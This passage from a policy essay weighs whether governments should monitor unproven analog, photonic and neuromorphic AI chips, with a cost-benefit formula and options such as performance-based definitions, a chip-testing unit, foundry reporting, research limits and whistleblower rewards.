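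*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors also use the records of companies that supply data centres, inspect suspect sites, and check that known data centres have no hidden rooms. Sales records are useful too, since buyers won't necessarily need fewer chips just because each chip is more efficient. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. But tracing works because a few well-known firms sell nearly all of those chips. A chip from an unfamiliar maker with an older factory might not appear in the count.

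### Whether a small chance is worth watching

Some people think regulators should ignore unproven chips. Regulators have limited staff, and smuggling and remote access already weaken the controls. The US government can also rewrite a definition in weeks if an unusual chip turns out to work. When it had a rule for analog chips, no analog chip on sale came near its threshold. Official interest might even help a start-up sell a weak claim to investors.

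But a new definition can't restrict a chip that a country makes and uses at home, and other defences take a long time to prepare. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip meters could take eight years to develop and deploy widely. A government that waits for volume production before it starts preparing would have only months.

People on the other side argue that even a rare break could undo controls that took years to build, so monitoring is worth its cost. Let $p$ be the yearly chance of a break, $L$ the loss it would cause, and $r$ the share of that loss that early warning would prevent. Monitoring at a yearly cost of $c$ pays for itself if

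$$p \times r \times L > c.$$

With $p = 0.5\%$ and $r = 10\%$, a team that costs $5 million a year is worthwhile if a break would cause more than $10 billion of damage. For a programme that costs $1 billion a year, the damage would have to exceed $2 trillion.

A sceptic can answer that a large enough $L$ would justify watching almost anything. The value of $r$ also needs defending, because even with early warning, the United States might not be able to do much about a working Chinese analog chip. Most breaks would also be partial. A chip that could run models but not train them would leave controls on training largely intact.

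The two sides may agree about $p$ and still disagree about the loss $L$. Someone who sees export controls as a way to keep a commercial or military lead can put a limit on $L$. The superintelligence treaty rests on the view that uncontrolled development could lead to human extinction, which makes almost any monitoring seem worth its cost. Even if $L$ is modest, a small monitoring team seems easy to justify, because it costs far less than governments already spend on enforcing the controls or developers spend on chips. The argument is much weaker for expensive measures against a chip that nobody has built.

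### What governments could do, and what it would cost

The easiest response is a definition that works for any technology. A regulator could measure how fast a chip runs or trains a standard model, and express the result as an equivalent number of H100s, instead of counting multiply-accumulates. Kashif and colleagues prefer rules that distinguish between architectures. Such rules suit devices that keep learning after sale, but they require regulators to predict which architectures will matter. A performance test avoids the need for that prediction, though someone has to choose the standard model, and an oscillator chip may not be able to run it. Broad wording could also burden makers of radar and camera chips with licence applications. Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing controlled technologies and thresholds at least once a year, which would limit the damage from a bad first version.

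A technical monitoring unit would buy new chips and test them under the conditions described above. The UK's AI Security Institute already evaluates AI models before release by agreement with their developers, and a hardware team could work similarly. It would need some laboratory equipment and a few highly paid chip engineers. Its main difficulty would be getting the chips, because a company with a disappointing chip could refuse to supply one and a Chinese state laboratory almost certainly would. The unit would then have to rely on scientific papers, patents and purchases through intermediaries.

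Reporting by chip factories would reach further. Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that chipmakers can see much of their customers' designs, and that inspectors can check a finished chip by taking it apart. US rules already place duties on advanced factories, and would have to be extended to large orders for AI chips on mature processes. This would burden many more companies, most of which make parts for cars, appliances and other ordinary products. Customers would worry about trade secrets, and factories in uncooperative countries wouldn't report. The draft treaty would require AI chip production to stop wherever inspectors couldn't track it, but the countries concerned would have to agree.

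The draft treaty would go further and restrict research on manufacturing AI chips and on designing faster or more efficient ones, partly because a data centre with efficient chips is easier to hide. To check compliance, Scher suggests working with Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, which sell the main chip-design software, and with the factories that give designers the technical files for each manufacturing process. This would probably catch a company preparing a commercial chip more easily than a university group building a small analog array in its laboratory.

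The restrictions would have major drawbacks. They would apply to Nvidia's next GPU as well as to photonic processors, so data centres would keep using more electricity than necessary. The restrictions could also discourage work on low-power chips for medical devices and robots, where neuromorphic designs work best, because the boundary between a sensor chip and an AI chip is hard to draw. The treaty's drafters themselves call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea". It makes sense only as part of a wider halt to AI development, which concern about exotic chips is not enough to justify.

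Ball argues that further chip controls give rival countries more reason to build their own computing industries. This concern applies to foundry reporting and on-chip meters, but much less to a team that only tests chips.

Governments could also rely less on controlling chips. They can test models for dangerous capabilities, require developers to protect model weights from theft, and reward whistleblowers. Scher points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. An employee can report a secret project whatever hardware it uses. But model tests require access to the models, and whistleblowing is dangerous in an authoritarian state. Rules on research are also hard to enforce. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models took less computing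 power than eight H100s provide. Barnett and Scher list alternatives to compute controls as an open research question.

Each measure could have its own trigger. Neutral definitions and a small testing team are cheap enough to start now. Older factories could reasonably be asked to report once an outside test had shown a tenfold whole-system lead on a large language model. That might leave two or three years to set up the reporting. Whistleblower rewards and model testing need not wait for a hardware trigger, because better software is already reducing the number of chips a dangerous project would need.
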